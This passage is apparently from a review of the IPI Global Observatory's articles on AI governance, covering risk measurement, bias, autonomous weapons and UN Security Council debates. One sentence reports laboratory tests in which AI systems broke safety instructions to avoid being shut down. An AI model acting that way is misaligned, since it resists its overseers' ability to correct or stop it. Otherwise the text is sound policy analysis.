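Outsiders know little of what people said about AI at IPI's meetings, but anyone can read the Global Observatory's few articles on the subject. Around the end of March 2026, the site listed three articles under the tag "AI", compared with 37 under "technology" and 210 under "peacekeeping". The AI tag misses some relevant articles. In June, the technology page also included two articles on bias in AI and a 2018 article on the UN's strategy for new technologies. That makes at least six articles that deal with AI at some length, and there may be more under other tags. The newest known article is from September 2025.

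Only the 2018 article is by a member of IPI's staff. Eduardo Albrecht and Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who wrote two of the three articles tagged "AI", both work with the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, which probably organised the 2018 conference at IPI. Katherine Chandler, who wrote about autonomous weapons, was a consultant for the UN's disarmament research institute. The Global Observatory has served partly as an outlet for UN-connected researchers writing about AI.

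### Who writes the rules

Robert Muggah wrote the IPI Global Observatory's *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI* (2024) three weeks after the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI with support from the United States and China. Muggah, a co-founder of the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, welcomed the resolution but argued that a divide was opening between the countries that write AI rules and those that will have to live with them.

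He cites a count by his own institute and the American think tank New America that found more than 470 sets of AI rules, standards and principles from over 60 countries, published between 2011 and 2024. Europe, the United States and China produced 63% of them, the rest of Asia 19%, Latin America and the Caribbean 5%, and Africa 2%. (Muggah does not explain the remaining 11%.) He found the pattern unsurprising, since most AI investment and talent is in the same few places. He saw a danger that the resulting rules would not fit the politics, economies and cultures of poorer countries.

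A count like this gives a company's voluntary pledge the same weight as the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law. It can show who writes documents about AI, but not whom they protect. It can also go out of date quickly. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of Muggah's main examples, an American executive order of October 2023. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) presents a database that appears to build on the same research, with a note on its methods.

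Later evidence suggests that more rules would not close the divide. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government without that expertise can copy a good law and still be unable to check whether a company obeys it.

Muggah recommended national AI authorities led by someone of cabinet rank, as in the United Arab Emirates, and more global regulation. For the latter, he suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published science but does not carry out inspections. The following year, the UN's member states created the Scientific Panel, which is closer to the IPCC.

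### Automated decisions by governments

Muggah was mostly concerned with how governments regulate companies, whereas Albrecht wrote about governments' own use of AI. His IPI Global Observatory article *Political Machines* (2025) draws on his book *Political Automation* and uses the term "political machines" for AI systems that support or automate government decisions, for example in policing, welfare and border control. Governments promised in the Global Digital Compact to promote transparency and human oversight of AI, but Albrecht pointed out that the compact does not specifically require them to disclose the systems they use themselves.

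His most detailed example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly told thousands of welfare recipients that they owed the government money. It ran for years before legal challenges exposed the errors, and it led to a settlement of A$1.8 billion. The scheme is good evidence that automated decisions can do harm when people cannot easily contest them, but not about AI in particular, because it averaged people's yearly income over two-week periods, which takes only simple arithmetic.

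Albrecht argued that people should know when a system makes decisions about them, be able to understand how it works, and have a clear way to get errors corrected. He also called for people to have a say in how governments use such systems, and cited a public register in Finland that invites comments on the government's AI. He wanted the law to protect freedom of thought against systems that manipulate emotions or choose what information a person sees.

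He mentioned the UN only briefly, as a user of predictive analytics in humanitarian work, but his demands would be hard to meet in a peace operation. Sarfati had worried that a model trained on biased records could steer patrols away from a neglected district. The people living there would not know that a model had rated the district safe, so they could not appeal.

Albrecht's own solution is more speculative. He imagined "digital citizens", AI agents that would draw on large amounts of personal data to represent real people. An aid organisation could ask them how recipients would respond to a new programme before starting it. People would set their agents' values and priorities, and the agents might debate policy with one another. Albrecht thought the idea would take decades to realise. It is in tension with the rest of his article, because the agents would need the same detailed personal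 data whose collection he criticises. Whoever ran them would gain considerable power, and a refugee who disagreed with her agent might struggle to be heard.

### Four ways to measure AI risk

A few weeks after the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel, Fournier-Tombs offered it advice in the IPI Global Observatory article *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. She had led research for the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she had an interest in its success. Her article is the closest of the three to IPI's usual subject, how the UN works.

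Fournier-Tombs wanted the panel to measure risk in a way it could repeat every year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether AI policies were working. This is a large task, since a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already lists about 1,600 AI risks. She therefore looked at how the UN monitors other dangers and described four approaches, which differ in who collects the data, who analyses them, and whether the result describes the world or individual countries.

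| Approach | Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Scale | Her examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN | Global | Climate change (IPCC) |
| UN assessment of countries | UN | UN | National | Famine risk |
| National reporting | National bodies | National bodies, then the UN | National and global | Epidemics, aviation, nuclear safety |
| Open data | UN | National bodies | National and global | World Bank climate data |

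AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, a risk she does not discuss, can show how the approaches would differ in practice.

In a global assessment, the panel would review the research on such attacks and judge whether AI was making them more common or more damaging. Every government would get the same answer, reached by the same method. But the panel might overlook a country where most hospitals depend on one outdated computer network.

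If the UN assessed countries one by one, its staff would score each on the same measures, such as attacks per hundred hospitals and the time needed to restore patient records. A bad score could trigger technical help. The famine system similarly rates food insecurity on a five-level scale, and crossing a threshold can trigger intervention. This approach would help countries with few experts of their own, but it would be expensive and require access to hospital records worldwide.

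Under national reporting, each country's health ministry or AI institute would count the attacks and send its results to the UN, which would combine them. National officials know their own hospitals best, but one ministry might count every attempted break-in and another only the attacks that closed a ward, which would make the country that counted more carefully look more dangerous. The UN mission in Mali had this problem on a small scale when its regional offices used different ways of counting the people affected by violence. Fournier-Tombs also expected some governments to send their reports late or incomplete.

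With open data, the UN would publish the figures and let each country work out its own risk. Outside researchers could check them, but a country without analysts would gain little.

Fournier-Tombs advised the panel to start with a global assessment and add national ones over time. Existing observatories at UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) could assess individual countries, and new national AI institutes could report on their own countries. She argued that national assessments matter because countries differ in their AI use, tolerance for risk and policies.

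Her claim that where there is little AI adoption, "there is not much AI risk" is doubtful. Criminals abroad can use AI to attack a hospital that uses none, and AI-generated disinformation crosses borders. A measure based on adoption would underrate the danger to countries that use little AI, which are often the least able to respond.

### What the panel did

The panel began as Fournier-Tombs had expected. On 1 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report, a global assessment by forty experts in seven areas, from economics to child safety. Later that month, the panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

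It is less clear whether the United Nations report allows comparison from year to year. Its executive summary has several figures that later editions could update. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. According to one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. These figures measure how capable, widely used and concentrated AI is, but not the harm it does. The summary also has no risk ratings for individual countries.

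The panel also said that governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but that by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Yearly measurement cannot solve this problem. Officials can count cyberattacks from the records they leave, but losing control of a highly autonomous system might happen only once, with no trend beforehand. For that kind of risk, the panel relied on early signs, such as laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

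A year before Fournier-Tombs's article, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) addressed the same problem in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, but focused more on who controls the text than on who collects the data. In the IPCC, government representatives approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives the findings political weight, but a full report usually takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could be fast, independent and politically accepted all at once.

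Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN process would write a narrower report every year on the risks of the most advanced AI. They advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because they feared it would dilute the material on risk without winning governments' support.

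The UN panel is much closer to the scientist-led model. Its members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the report's content. Fears that the report would be diluted look exaggerated so far, since the executive summary covers catastrophic outcomes and the lack of reliable ways to control autonomous systems. It is harder to judge from one presentation in Geneva whether governments will treat the findings as their own.

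Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led more than 100 experts in producing the independent *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union. He also co-chairs the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues had suggested coordinating the two efforts by sharing experts, but warned against tying them together too closely. Bengio's dual role should make coordination easy, but it also means that agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Fournier-Tombs did not discuss the independent report, which affects how much the UN panel needs to do itself.

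### Bias and autonomous weapons

The only known Global Observatory article mainly about autonomous weapons, *AI is Often Biased* (2021), is older than these three. Chandler, who teaches at Georgetown University, wrote it four days before governments met in Geneva to negotiate a draft paper on such weapons. The draft referred to "social biases, including gender and racial bias". Some governments opposed this wording, arguing in part that researchers had yet to establish whether AI systems were biased.

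Chandler replied with evidence from civilian systems, including a review of 133 biased systems, of which 44% showed gender bias and 26% showed both gender and racial bias. The review covered only systems already known to be biased, so it shows what kinds of bias occur but not how common bias is. Her argument does not depend on the percentages, because the governments had asked whether AI systems could be biased at all, and a few well-documented cases are enough to answer that.

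Chandler acknowledged that there was less research on military systems, but reasoned about how they might fail. A targeting system might treat civilian men as fighters because most fighters in its data were men. It might also fail to recognise women of colour as people because its training images included few of them. A system could avoid one of these errors and still make the other, so each needs its own test. Chandler proposed an audit of design, testing and use, in which experts would compare results by gender, age, race and disability.

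Her appeal had little immediate effect on the negotiations. UNIDIR, the UN disarmament research institute that Chandler advised, reports in its *Gender Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems LAWS Factsheet* (2024) that governments discussed gender bias in 2022 and 2023 but left it out of the final documents. A group of countries brought the issue back in a 2024 working paper. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined it at greater length in *Bias in military AI* (2024), which traces bias to society, to how developers process data and build algorithms, and to how people use the finished system. An audit of the software alone would miss much of the bias that comes from use.

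The IPI Global Observatory's *Addressing Gender Bias to Achieve Ethical AI* (2023), by Ardra Manasi, Subadra Panchanadeswaran and Emily Sours, is about civilian AI. One of their examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool learned to prefer the language of successful male candidates, and Amazon abandoned it. Manasi, Panchanadeswaran and Sours wanted governments to address gender bias in the Global Digital Compact, which was then under negotiation.

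### IPI and the Security Council's debates

The closest thing to an IPI view on AI in the Global Observatory is a 2018 article by Daniel Forti, then a policy analyst at the institute, though it is a signed article and not an institutional position. Forti reviewed António Guterres's new strategy on technology for the UN system. He approved of its case for collective action and its plans for the UN to use more technology itself, citing as an example a UN review that had used machine learning to find patterns in interviews with peacekeepers. He criticised Guterres for paying little attention to unequal internet access and thought the hardest task would be getting governments to agree on common principles. He also noted that Guterres recognised the Security Council might be slow to take up the security risks of new technology.

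The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI almost five years later, on 18 July 2023, at Britain's initiative. The speakers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. That month, in his New Agenda for Peace, Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control, according to UNRIC's *UN addresses AI and the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The United States convened another Council meeting on AI in December 2024. South Korea's president chaired a high-level debate on 24 September 2025, and on 2 September 2026 Council members held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict.

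Autonomous weapons are mainly dealt with in the Geneva talks, not in the Security Council. In its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross presented the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as a chance to open negotiations on a new protocol.

No IPI article on these Council meetings or on the technology proposals in the New Agenda for Peace has been found so far, though IPI may well have published one under an unrelated tag or elsewhere on its website. Nothing found from IPI compares with what several other institutes have produced.

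### What other institutes have published

The Center on International Cooperation, IPI's neighbour at New York University, has examined the UN's institutions in the most detail. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) covers what governments should discuss at the Dialogue and how to organise it. The Center's *Aware but Unwired* identifies five gaps in how the Security Council deals with AI. The Council has no regular access to technical experts. It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. It struggles to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm. It has not worked out when AI creates a "threat to the peace", the legal finding that must come before sanctions or military action. It also uses AI less in its own work than other parts of the UN do.

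The center favors regular briefings and better use of existing tools, such as the expert groups that monitor sanctions. It does not recommend a new Council body on AI, because the permanent members would not agree to one. It also argues that repeated references to ideas like "meaningful human control" can gradually help create customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. That would require states to act on the principle as well as endorse it, and the governments developing military AI have the strongest reasons not to act on it.

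Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work, reached a similar conclusion, calling the Council's engagement with new technology "limited, fragmented, and politically contested". *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, by Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, starts from a joint statement on AI that four Council members issued in late 2025. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that has worked with IPI on other subjects, has warned that neglecting new technologies puts the Council's future viability in question.

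SIPRI reports in its 2026 yearbook that governments have widened their discussions since 2023 from autonomous weapons to other military uses of AI. By 2025 they were paying particular attention to decision support systems, partly because of reports of AI use in Gaza and Ukraine. These systems help commanders analyse intelligence or select targets, while a person still makes the final decision. In June 2026 governments held the first UN meeting devoted to military AI (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). None of the six Global Observatory articles is about decision support, and the only one mainly about weapons predates the shift in governments' discussions.

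The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Global Observatory publishes short commentary, while the other institutes wrote research reports. IPI's own research is more useful on one question those institutes raise. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the Council start with AI for conflict prevention and peace operations, because the permanent members are less likely to object to that than to limits on their weapons. Sarfati's and Oksamytna's papers for IPI show that this would still be difficult because of inconsistent records and the gap between warning and response.
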